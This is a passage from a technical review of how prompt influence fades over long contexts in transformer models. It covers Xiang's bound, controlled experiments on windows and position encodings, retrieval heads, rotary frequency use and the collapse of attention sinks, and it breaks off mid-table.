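In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how much of a prompt's influence remains as more text follows it. Xiang put the same human-written text after two different prompts and compared the model's residual streams at the same points in that text. Because the text was identical, any difference between the streams had to come from the prompts. Continuations written by the model would have differed from each other and added differences of their own.

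The main tests used 100 pairs each of four kinds of prompts: sentences that differed in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. Each pair had eight continuations from Wikipedia articles. Xiang measured the part of the difference that all eight continuations shared, for up to 1,024 tokens in Pythia models and 2,048 in Qwen models.

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference. For a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, the difference after t further tokens is at most

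C · P · (L + ln t)^(L − 1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on t or P. The 1/t comes from dilution, because a fixed prompt makes up a shrinking share of the tokens available to each query. The logarithm comes from later tokens that pick up information from the prompt and pass it on, which slows the decline. For a given continuation, the prompt's direct influence on the next token must therefore eventually approach zero.

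The proof assumes ordinary softmax attention with bounded scores, and vectors that don't come too close to zero before normalisation. Xiang checked the last condition on the measured texts but did not prove it in general. The proof covers rotary embeddings and NoPE, but not sliding windows, ALiBi or logarithmic scaling.

Xiang stresses that the limit is uninformative about trained models at the lengths measured. It becomes informative only when the text length t is much larger than the prompt length P times e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores a query gives. In the first three layers of the trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the typical gap was 17 to 18 points, so e^Δ was above 10 million. For a 30-token prompt, the text would have to be much longer than 300 million tokens. Such wide gaps also suggest that trained heads can score a strong match high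 enough to withstand dilution in much longer texts than those Xiang used.

The measured decline was close to a power law, in which the difference shrinks in proportion to t^(−α). This α is unrelated to the residual share above. Pure dilution would give an α of 1. In trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At an α of 0.6, 25% of the difference remains when the text is ten times as long, and 6% remains when it is 100 times as long. The table shows averages over the four kinds of prompt pairs.

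| Model | First layer, trained | Last layer, trained | Last layer, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.55 | – |

Training made the prompt's influence fade faster. In untrained models, nearly all of the late difference in the deeper layers came through later tokens that had picked up information from the prompt. Pythia 160M began to lose this indirect influence within its first billion training tokens, before attention sinks appeared. The influence faded at nearly the same rate however much the prompts differed. In the last layer of the trained model, the exponent was 0.69 for prompts that differed in one word and 0.70 for unrelated prompts.

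In the first layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B, attention to the prompt fell roughly as 1/t but fluctuated by about 30% around that trend. Xiang suspects that rotary embeddings cause the fluctuation because their rotating pairs partly cancel at some distances, but did not test this.

To test whether dilution caused the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the text's length. At full strength, this boost would exactly cancel dilution if attention were spread evenly. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long passage at the start of the continuation.

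| Boost in Pythia 160M | Exponent in last layer | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – |
| Prompt, half strength | 0.48 | +2.6% |
| Prompt, full strength | 0.25 | +16.1% |
| Control passage, full strength | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these models. The test shows that increasing attention to the prompt preserves its influence, but the increase could also compensate for other causes of low attention, such as a learned preference for recent text. Adjusting each head separately stopped the decline but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

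The boost also improved instruction-following. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A half-strength boost raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the share of answers in which the larger model wrote about the instruction itself in the second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

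The larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations without a boost, and throughout 84% and 91% with two mild boosts that grew with length. Constant boosts of the same average size gave 84% and 88%. With only 32 conversations per setting, these differences could be due to chance. Since a constant boost worked about as well, Xiang attributes the benefit to the extra attention itself, not to the way the boost grows. Replies became about 10% shorter.

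A prompt can also keep influencing a model through the text it causes the model to write, as when the coding assistant restates the rule about logs. When Xiang let models continue freely, a simple classifier could still identify which of two languages the prompt had used from the generated words alone, with 81% to 84% accuracy after 512 tokens. It could no longer detect differences in detail, wording or genre.

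The measurements of fading used small models and Wikipedia text unrelated to the prompts, so the prompts were of little use for predicting the text. The prompt's keys and values also remained in the cache. A model might therefore still find the rule about logs once the disk is full and a query matches the rule's key, even if the prompt made little difference to the residual stream while the model processed unrelated text.

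## Experiments that train models with different encodings and windows

The Pythia and Qwen models that Xiang measured differ in training data and size as well as architecture, so we can't trace a difference in how fast a prompt fades to any single design choice. Most comparisons of released models have this problem. Changing a finished model, for instance by adding a window, avoids it but gives the model no chance to adapt. The cleanest test of an architecture is to train several models from scratch on the same data, varying only the position encoding, the window size or the mix of layers.

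Three studies have run such experiments with hybrid models. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, varied the window size in models that mostly combine windowed layers with recurrent ones. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, compared full attention with six hybrids, three with windows and three with recurrent layers. Liu and colleagues, in the October 2026 study of hybrid models mentioned earlier, trained first on short texts and then on longer ones.

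| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Length of training texts | Windows compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabannes and colleagues | 1.4 and 7 billion | 150 billion | 16,000 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 71 to 665 million | up to about 100 billion | 16,000 | 128, 512 and 2,048 |
| Liu and colleagues | 376 million to 3 billion | 50 billion, then 5 billion | 4,000, then 32,000 | 128 to 4,096 |

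The models aren't perfectly matched. Qiao and colleagues chose a learning rate and batch size that worked well for the full-attention model and used them for every hybrid too, which may slightly favour full attention. One type of recurrent layer was also 5% to 8% larger than the full-attention layer it replaced. These differences are still far smaller than those between, say, Gemma and Llama.

### Removing rotation from full-attention layers

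Kazemnejad and colleagues drew attention to models without position encoding (NoPE) in 2023, when their small NoPE models handled longer inputs better than models with rotary embeddings or ALiBi. However, Liu and colleagues report that the training loss of their language models with no position encoding in any layer fluctuated strongly.

Two later designs, RNoPE by Yang and colleagues and SWAN by Puvvada and colleagues, combine NoPE layers with rotary layers that are limited to a window on long texts, as Llama 4 does. According to Liu and colleagues, this combination gives strong length extrapolation. The RNoPE experiments also showed better retrieval within the training length.

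Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the encoding by training two hybrids, one with rotary embeddings in its full-attention layers and the other with NoPE. Both had 128-token windows and three windowed layers for every full-attention layer. The table shows average RULER scores for models with one billion parameters. "Score scaling" is the logarithmic scaling described in the previous section, applied to the NoPE layers.

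| Model and training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *After training on 4,000-token texts* | | | | | |
| Full attention in every layer, RoPE | 37.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hybrid, RoPE | 34.8 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Hybrid, NoPE | 44.8 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| Hybrid, NoPE, score scaling | 44.8 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 35.1 |
| *After further training on 32,000-token texts* | | | | | |
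| Full attention in every layer, RoPE | 39.6 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 15.2 |
| Hybrid, RoPE | 43.8 | 40.7 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid, NoPE | 50.7 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 15.7 |

Before the models had trained on longer texts, the encoding made a large difference. At 8,000 tokens, twice the training length, removing the rotation raised the hybrid's score by 24 points, and score scaling then added fewer than 5. At 32,000 tokens, removing the rotation added 12 points and score scaling added another 28. Unfamiliar rotary angles therefore seem to cause most of the loss just beyond the training length, while dilution seems to matter more in much longer texts. The smaller models followed the same pattern. The researchers didn't report score scaling for the rotary hybrid, so we can't tell from these results how much scaling alone would have helped.

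Further training on longer texts removed most of the difference between the encodings. At 32,000 tokens, the gap between the two hybrids shrank from 12 points to 5, and the model with full attention in every layer rose from zero to the highest score of the three. Some of the improvement may come from the larger rotary base that Liu and colleagues used at this stage. Rotary embeddings can thus make distant text almost unusable for a model that has not trained at that length, but the effect is much smaller after such training.

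In models that mix rotary and NoPE heads within each layer, Liu and colleagues usually got the best results with one NoPE head for every three rotary heads. A higher share of NoPE weakened performance beyond the training length.

Qiao and colleagues found that NoPE can also help within the training length, where training has already covered every rotary angle. Their hybrid models alternated full-attention layers with layers that had a 128-token window. The table shows results for models with 665 million parameters. The texts were 16,000 tokens long in every row except the last.

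| Test | Full attention in every layer, RoPE | Hybrid, RoPE | Hybrid, NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight needle tests | 67.1 | 65.9 | 82.3 |
| One fact among a few similar ones | 95.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Several facts under one name | 36.3 | 44.1 | 85.5 |
| Chain of variable assignments | 3.4 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most frequent words in the text | 40.2 | 35.0 | 0.5 |
| Average of 19 short-text benchmarks | 40.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

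Using windows in half of the layers hardly changed the average needle score. But the model with full attention in every layer was 12 points better at picking one fact from a few similar ones. After further training at 32,000 tokens, the gap at that length was about 20 points. A system prompt with many similar rules could pose a similar problem.

Replacing rotary embeddings with NoPE in the full-attention layers raised the hybrid's average needle-retrieval score by 16 points. The gain was 18 points in the 217-million-parameter version, from 49.6 to 67.8. But the score for identifying the most frequent words, another use of distant text, fell almost to zero. It also fell by more than half in the smaller model and in the larger model at 32,000 tokens, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

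DroPE, a method by Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, removes rotary embeddings from a model after pretraining to extend its context. Liu and colleagues tried a similar switch. They trained hybrids with rotary full-attention layers on short texts, then changed those layers to NoPE for the longer texts. They found no consistent pattern across models and sizes. The next table gives RULER scores at 64,000 tokens for the three-billion-parameter models. The other layers in these models used sliding-window attention or one of two kinds of linear attention, gated linear attention (GLA) or Gated DeltaNet (GDN).

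| Other layers | RoPE throughout | RoPE, then NoPE | NoPE throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 17.1 | 18.4 | 32.5 |
| GLA | 26.8 | 38.0 | 42.5 |
| GDN | 22.0 | 35.6 | 37.2 |

At this length, twice that of the longest training texts, the late switch helped all three hybrids, but it helped the windowed one only slightly. At lengths up to 32,000 tokens, it improved the GLA hybrid, made the windowed hybrid worse and had mixed effects on the GDN hybrid. At 64,000 tokens, using NoPE from the start worked better than the late switch in all three. These models were all hybrids, so the results may not carry over to models with full attention and rotary embeddings in every layer.

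### Which layers carry distant information

Qiao and colleagues tested which layers their hybrids relied on for distant text. They took the 217-million-parameter models after the longest training run and limited one type of layer at a time to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens.

They measured the effect with LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only tokens whose prediction benefits from distant text. To find these tokens, a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicts each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the nearby part. A token counts if the full text lowers its loss by more than 2 (raising its probability at least sevenfold) and gives it a probability above about 14%. In government reports averaging 13,300 tokens, only 78 tokens per report met these conditions.

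In every hybrid, LongPPL rose sharply when the full-attention layers lost access to distant text but hardly changed when the other layers did. The small change was expected for the windowed layers, whose windows were at most 2,048 tokens long. It is more informative for the recurrent layers, which could in principle carry information from any distance but evidently carried little from distant text when full attention was available.

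In a second test, Qiao and colleagues hid one of eight numbers in a 16,000-token text and asked for it at the end. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the number from the residual stream at the last token. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. In the hybrid with 128-token windows, accuracy rose from 33% to 77% at one full-attention layer, fell to 62% at the windowed layer after it, and peaked at 85% in a later full-attention layer. Information about the number reached the end of the text mainly through full attention, as the earlier Gemma 4 example and the rule about logs would suggest.

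Small models need a larger share of full-attention layers. When Qiao and colleagues used three windowed layers for every full-attention layer instead of one, ordinary loss stayed almost the same. LongPPL was worse in the smallest models, which had only ten or twelve layers, but the gap closed as the models grew. Models that split full and windowed attention between the heads of each layer reached similar final results but learned more slowly.

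### How a larger window can weaken recall

Cabannes and colleagues found that models with larger windows can do worse on needle tests, even though each windowed layer sees more text. Their main models alternated windowed layers with xLSTM layers, a recurrent type with a fixed-size memory, and had no full attention. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model with 128-token windows averaged about 34% across needle tests of different lengths, while the one with 2,048-token windows averaged about 18%. At 131,000 tokens, eight times the training length, models with shorter windows found a single hidden number in about 30% of trials, while the 2,048-token model found it in almost none.

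The model with 2,048-token windows did better on short-text measures than the model with 128-token windows, but it was the worst at finding distant facts. Its perplexity on code was 2.52, compared with 2.55 for the 128-token model, and its average score on 12 short benchmarks was 40.9, compared with 39.8.

Cabannes and colleagues think the large window left the recurrent layers undertrained, because most of the information needed to predict the next token lies within 2,048 tokens, and windowed attention retrieves it more precisely than a recurrent memory can. Two further results support this explanation. A model with only 2,048-token windowed layers did about as well on the needle tests as the hybrid with the same window, so the recurrent layers were adding little. When the researchers randomly switched between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens during training, the 1.4-billion-parameter model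 recovered an average of 35%, even though it used the full 2,048-token window in the test. The harm therefore came from training with the large window throughout rather than from using it at test time.

The effect was smaller in models with seven billion parameters.

| Seven-billion-parameter model | Average on needle tests | Average on short benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 128-token windows | 34.8 | 48.8 |
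| Hybrid, 2,048-token windows | 29.5 | 49.3 |
| Hybrid, random switching | 37.9 | 49.5 |
| Recurrent layers only | 37.2 | 48.2 |

The gap between the two fixed windows was 5 points, compared with 16 in the smaller models. Purely recurrent layers also did better than either hybrid with a fixed window. To switch windows randomly, Cabannes and colleagues used the short window in three quarters of the training batches, then used only the long window for the last 10% of training.

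The advantage of short windows also didn't extend to more varied tasks. On LongBench, a collection of tasks such as answering questions about documents and summarising them, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 10.7 with 128-token windows and 11.1 with 2,048-token windows. On BABILong, which asks questions about facts scattered through a long text, it scored 4.7 with the short windows and 7.3 with the long ones. When Cabannes and colleagues replaced the xLSTM layers with Gated DeltaNet, the model with the short window scored 12 points higher on a needle test but again scored lower on both benchmarks. Chance could account for much of the difference between scores this low, but the results give no reason to expect short windows to help with every long text.

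Cabannes and colleagues repeated the needle tests with full attention in place of the recurrent layers, and larger windows again lowered accuracy at lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Qiao and colleagues studied this case in more detail. After short training, their hybrid with 2,048-token windows had a much higher LongPPL than their hybrids with smaller windows, although ordinary loss was nearly the same.

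Qiao and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B's predictions on long documents depended on earlier tokens at different distances, to see how much there was to learn at each. The dependence was still considerable between 512 and 2,048 tokens but levelled off beyond that. A 2,048-token window therefore covers most of what helps to predict the next token, and the full-attention layers gain little from attending further back. In training runs of 4,000 steps, the attention head that ended up best at finding the needle received hardly any useful training for the first 1,500 steps when the windows were 2,048 tokens long. With shorter windows, it started learning much earlier.

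Training data is thus part of the cause, as Shang and colleagues suspected for the slow rotary pairs. If more documents required a model to use text from 10,000 tokens back, a large window would be a worse substitute for full attention.

Qiao and colleagues conclude that longer training closes the gap. They modelled the logarithm of LongPPL as

a · N^(−α) + b · D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four values are fitted separately for each architecture. They fitted the curves to their three smallest model sizes and checked them against a fourth. When extended to the 665-million-parameter size, the curves for all the hybrids approached that of full attention as training continued. At that size, however, the researchers had trained only the full-attention model and the hybrids with 128-token windows, so the prediction for larger windows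 is an extrapolation.

Their classifier test suggests that some of the gap can last. After about 100 billion training tokens, the classifier recovered the hidden number from the best layer of the 217-million-parameter model with 73% accuracy when the windows were 2,048 tokens long. Accuracy was 87% with 512-token windows, 85% with 128-token windows and 95% with full attention in every layer. A classifier can miss information that the model could use, so these figures don't directly contradict the fitted curves, but they make complete convergence less certain.

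### Why larger windows can help later in training

The best window size can change when a model moves from short training texts to longer ones. Liu and colleagues compared hybrids with 128-token windows to hybrids with linear attention, before and after the second stage of training. All the hybrids used NoPE in their full-attention layers. The table shows the average of RULER and BABILong scores at lengths from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, for models with one billion parameters.

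| Other layers | After 4,000-token texts | Same, with score scaling | After 32,000-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-token windows | 23.8 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| GLA | 17.0 | 18.9 | 41.9 |
| GDN | 19.2 | 20.2 | 39.0 |

The windowed hybrid led in length extrapolation but came last after context extension. It did better with score scaling and no extra training than after 5 billion tokens of training on longer texts. The drop in ranking occurred at every learning rate that Liu and colleagues tried, and also when they placed all the windowed or linear layers below the full-attention ones. It nearly disappeared when they mixed the types of attention within each layer. The averages after context extension were then 40.8 for windows, 41.7 for GLA and 40.1 for GDN.

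The linear-attention hybrids have no rotary embeddings, but they had failed on long texts for a reason similar to the problem with rotary angles. Their recurrent layers carry an implicit position signal, because older information fades at each step, and on long texts this signal goes beyond the range seen in training. In one needle test at 64,000 tokens, a GDN hybrid with 776 million parameters never found the fact, with or without score scaling. When Liu and colleagues limited the recurrent layers to roughly the latest 4,000 tokens, the model found it in 53% of trials, and adding score scaling raised this to 90%.

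The windowed hybrid didn't have this problem. In the second stage, however, its predictions improved a lot near the start of the text but only slightly at later positions. The query and key matrices of the windowed layers also changed much more than those of the full-attention layers, even though a layer with a 128-token window can't learn to use distant text directly. Liu and colleagues call this a short-context learning trap.

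They then enlarged the windows for the second stage so that the layers that were changing most could learn from longer distances. In separate experiments, they used larger windows from the start of training on short texts. The next table uses the same average as the previous one, and its first-stage results include score scaling.

| Window (tokens) | First stage, 376M | First stage, 776M | Second stage, 376M | Second stage, 776M |
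|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 21.8 | 27.8 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| 256 | 27.3 | 28.6 | 23.5 | 26.7 |
| 512 | 25.4 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 |
| 1,024 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 26.5 | 29.2 |
| 2,048 | 21.3 | 24.3 | 27.5 | 30.6 |
| 4,096 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.1 |

In the first stage, windows of 256 or 512 tokens worked best and very large ones were clearly worse. In the second stage, a larger window nearly always helped. However, when Liu and colleagues enlarged the windows between stages, they also raised the rotary base of the windowed layers, from 10,000 at 128 tokens to 50 million at 2,048, so window size was not the only change.

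The results are compatible with those of Qiao and colleagues, who trained on 16,000-token texts from the start and kept each window size fixed. Early in training, full-attention layers still have to learn to retrieve distant text, and a large window in the other layers makes that retrieval less necessary. By the second stage, the full-attention layers have already learned it from shorter texts, so a larger window does less harm and gives the windowed layers something useful to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the window between stages, as developers already do with the rotary base.

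Liu and colleagues also changed the training objective to LongCE, which gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. With LongCE and 2,048-token windows in the second stage, the one-billion-parameter hybrid's average rose from 32.1 to 40.6, close to the averages of the linear-attention hybrids. The three-billion-parameter model's average rose from 41.0 to 51.3, compared with 49.7 for the GDN hybrid. Much of the windowed hybrids' disadvantage after context extension therefore came from how they were trained.

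### Limits of the evidence

The largest model in these comparisons that included full attention had three billion parameters, and none of the three studies trained a model on more than about 150 billion tokens. If a large window mainly delays learning, its effect could be much weaker in a model that trains for much longer. The gap was also smaller at seven billion parameters in the experiments of Cabannes and colleagues, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger models.

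Most of the clear differences come from tests in which a model is asked for a hidden fact by name. On harder tasks, the models often scored too low for a useful comparison. Qiao and colleagues report no score above 9% on chains of variable assignments, so the experiments can't show whether windows make such reasoning harder for a more capable model.

These were also base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. They could not yet reliably answer directly, so Qiao and colleagues scored the short benchmarks by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. The experiments can show whether an architecture makes the rule about logs easier to find, but not whether an assistant that finds the rule would apply it when the disk fills up.

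## Measurements inside trained models

Training many versions of a large assistant model would be too expensive, so researchers examine already trained models to find the parts that handle distant text. They record attention weights, switch off attention heads, and train small classifiers on the residual stream.

Attention weights are easy to record, but a high weight doesn't show that a model used a token's content, because a head adds each token's value multiplied by its weight. Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to the first token, with the value (0.01, 0.02), and 5% to the rule about logs, with the value (3, 1). The rule then contributes about eight times as much as the first token. Attention sinks work in roughly this way. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Needs to Focus* that the numbers in a sink's value vector vary much less than those of other tokens, so the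 sink has little influence despite its weight. Even a large contribution may make no difference if later layers ignore it. Nor does a low weight show that the model didn't use a token's content, since a later token may already have picked up the information.

Switching a head off gives stronger evidence. If a model fails a test without that head but passes without a randomly chosen one, it needed that head for the test. But other heads can take over, so passing without a head doesn't prove that the head normally does nothing. A head can also matter only because it prepares information for another. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes retrieval as writing followed by reading. First, some heads tag each token with the token before it, so in "never delete logs", the token "logs" gets the tag "delete". When "delete"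 appears again much later, an induction head can search for that tag and copy "logs". Retrieval fails without the tagging heads, even though they attend no further back than one token. A sliding-window layer could therefore do the tagging.

A classifier can show that the residual stream contains some information, but not that the model uses it. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used the last layer's state to predict fairly accurately which heads were copying from a hidden fact. That state also correlated strongly with the heads that would copy one and two tokens later, at 0.93 and 0.92. They see this as a sign of internal planning, but the hidden fact was a long random identifier, so a signal that copying was under way would predict more copying even without a plan.

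### Heads that copy from distant text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that a small share of heads does most of the copying in needle tests. They tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, running about 600 tests per model on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They counted a head as copying when the token it attended to most was in the hidden fact and matched the token the model wrote next. A head's retrieval score is the average share of the fact's tokens that it copies.

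Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero. When the researchers switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. With only the strongest heads off, models often recovered part of the fact, such as the advice to eat a sandwich but not which park to eat it in. With more heads off, their answers were fluent but made up.

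The heads also mattered outside needle tests. Switching them off in Mistral 7B lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%. On mathematics and knowledge questions, it had little effect when the model answered immediately but lowered scores considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning, which requires referring back to the question and earlier steps.

Fine-tuning and context extension left the pattern largely unchanged. Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its descendants, but below 0.1 between different model families. A version of Llama 2 7B extended from 4,000 to 80,000 tokens used the same heads as the original. Context extension therefore seems to adapt existing heads to longer distances more than it creates new ones.

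Lin and colleagues later identified the copying heads separately for each token a model generated. They confirmed that few heads copy at any one moment, but found that many more do so over time.

| Model | Heads in total | Copying at an average token | Copying at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 13 | 238 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 10 | 149 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20 | 415 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 6 | 172 |
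| Phi-4 mini | 768 | 6 | 176 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the heads that were copying at each step almost eliminated retrieval, while switching off the same number of the highest-scoring heads overall did much less damage. The comparison favours the first method, however, because the researchers ran each step once to see which heads supported the correct token, then repeated it without exactly those heads. A fixed list can't be adjusted to each step in this way. Still, removing 20 heads chosen at each step cut accuracy from 100% to zero even though several of the usual retrieval heads became active in their place, so the fixed list alone doesn't account for retrieval.

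Models also differ in how much their retrieval depends on a few heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found that retrieval was concentrated in a few heads in Llama 3.1 8B but more spread out in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3 7B, where other heads partly compensated when the retrieval heads were turned off. They then trained each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads off. Llama's average score on long-context tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when the worse answers were produced by turning off random heads instead. Qwen's rose from 44.7 to 45.6, slightly less than with random heads. The training conversations averaged fewer than 600 tokens, so Llama's performance at 128,000 tokens could be improved somewhat without long training texts or a new position encoding.

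The list of heads also depends on how researchers choose them. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) selected heads by how much attention passes from a question to the relevant text in realistic tasks. They then gave a model only the passages these heads picked out. On two tests of reasoning over long texts, results improved by more than 10% over giving it the full text. Heads can thus locate relevant text that a model then uses poorly. This suggests that the surrounding material is a cause, since rotary angles or windows that hid the text would have hidden it from these heads too.

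Some designs use this specialisation to save memory. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) keeps the full KV cache only for retrieval heads and discards distant tokens for the others. If the selection misses a head that a task occasionally needs, that head loses access to the distant text, as it would in a windowed layer.

### Which rotary pairs trained models use

Retrieval heads rely mainly on the slow rotary pairs. Chiang and Yogatama tested this by giving three models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. They blanked out either the fastest or the slowest 32 of the 128 query coordinates in heads that attended strongly to the documents.

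| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Without fastest 32 | Without slowest 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

When Chiang and Yogatama removed only the slowest 16 coordinates in Llama, accuracy was 14% with the answer in the first document and 52% with it in the last, right before the question. The slow coordinates therefore seem to matter most over long distances, although Qwen did equally badly wherever the answer was. The researchers had first measured how much each coordinate affected a head's output, but they point out that a coordinate can have a large effect without helping the model answer correctly. Removing coordinates avoids this problem by measuring the change in accuracy directly.

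This preference for slow pairs comes from training. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* measured how strongly each pair contributed to attention scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The pairs contributed almost equally before training, but a limited range of slow pairs dominated afterward. This pattern was nearly the same for general instructions and mathematics problems.

The paper explains the pattern by the distances over which training text contains useful information. A pair that turns by θ per token separates distance r from distance zero by

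1 − cos(θr)

This contrast grows with distance until the pair has made half a turn, then shrinks, so a far token begins to resemble a near one. Faster rotation gives more contrast but reaches half a turn sooner. If useful information lies at most W tokens back, the best speed is the fastest one that stays within half a turn over W tokens:

θ = π / W

The ideal pair has a period of 2,000 tokens for dependencies of up to 1,000 tokens, and a period of 200,000 for the rule about logs, which is 100,000 tokens back. A base of 500,000 provides pairs that slow, but on this account, a model will learn to use them for such distances only if its training texts contain dependencies that long.

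To test the prediction, the researchers trained small attention-only networks on sequences of 4,096 numbers. Each sequence was divided into blocks, and each number was its block's hidden value plus random noise. Only the block length changed between runs, from 32 to 2,048. The networks' average rotation speed, weighted by how much they used each pair, was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π (3.14) divided by the block length. In a second experiment, 12-layer language models trained on mathematics problems with more steps, and therefore longer dependencies, also shifted to slower pairs.

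The first experiment separates the data from the length of the training texts, which most other evidence doesn't. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found that queries and keys in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi-3 models are especially large in a narrow band of pairs. They estimate its position from the base b and training length L as pair

(d/2) · log_b(L / 3.66)

which is the pair whose cosine varies most over the training texts. For Llama 3 8B this gives pair 38, and the average measured position was about 43. In *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models of up to 2.5 billion parameters learned the rotation speeds themselves. They nearly stopped the slowest pairs and developed one pair that strongly encoded distance, with a period of about 2.2 times the training length. That is slightly less than half a turn over the longest training text, as the π/W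 rule would predict if useful information extended over the whole text. But longer texts change both the dependencies and the range of angles a model sees, so these two studies can't tell which of them matters.

Oka and colleagues also stopped the rotation of slow pairs in trained models. With the slowest quarter unrotated, Llama 3's perplexity stayed at 2.29, which they take as a sign that the model hardly uses those pairs for position. However, the test texts had only 4,096 tokens, and these pairs turn by at most about 13° over that length anyway, so the result provides little evidence about long distances. It also does not conflict with the result of Chiang and Yogatama, who removed the coordinates entirely rather than just their rotation. Phi-3 was an exception, with perplexity rising from 2.8 to 46 when only the slowest tenth of pairs was unrotated.

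The band stayed in nearly the same place after context extension with YaRN, LongRoPE or Llama 3's own method. Extended models therefore apply what they learned over short distances to long ones, which helps if the relevant distances grow with the length of the text. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* finds that ordinary language roughly meets this condition, because its dependencies look similar at different scales. Arithmetic doesn't, because adding problems to a text doesn't move the digits within each problem farther apart. After interpolation to 16,000 tokens, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of about 16 on the digits of answers, worse than the 10 expected from random guessing.

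Training data is thus another serious possible explanation, besides the rotary encoding, for poor use of distant text. Two models with the same base could differ greatly in how well they use such text if only one had trained on documents that often required information from 100,000 tokens back. However, the controlled experiments used small models and artificial or mathematical data, so they don't show how much of the weakness in a large assistant comes from its data.

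### How long inputs disable attention sinks

Unfamiliar rotary angles can also disrupt heads that do not depend on distant text. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. In a typical head, the keys form one tight cluster and the queries another. The two clusters point in roughly opposite directions, so most attention scores are negative. The attention sink's key vector is very short, so its score is close to zero, which is the highest score unless another key matches the query unusually well.

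If the sink scores 0 and 8,000 ordinary keys each score −10, the sink gets 73% of the weight. If rotation then raises the scores of 100 of those keys to 2, the sink's share falls to about 0.1%, and the head adds a mixture of irrelevant content to the residual stream.

Wertheimer and colleagues measured a similar collapse in Llama 3 8B. Up to the model's training length of 8,192 tokens, the clusters stayed apart and the sink kept a fairly stable share of attention. Beyond that length, the clusters spread out and overlapped, the highest scores rose, and the sink's share fell towards zero. When the researchers left out the rotation, the sink's share stayed roughly constant as the text grew, so dilution alone can't explain the collapse. Other keys outscore the first token here even though it is still available, unlike in a model whose window has moved past it.

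Their modified encoding, RoPE-ID, rotates only half of the coordinates, so the other half keeps keys and queries apart. Each rotating pair completes at least two turns within the training length, so longer texts bring no new angles. The researchers trained models with one and three billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, in texts of about 4,000 tokens, and tested them on RULER without further training.

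| Encoding | 1B, 4,000 tokens | 1B, 8,000 | 1B, 16,000 | 3B, 4,000 | 3B, 8,000 | 3B, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
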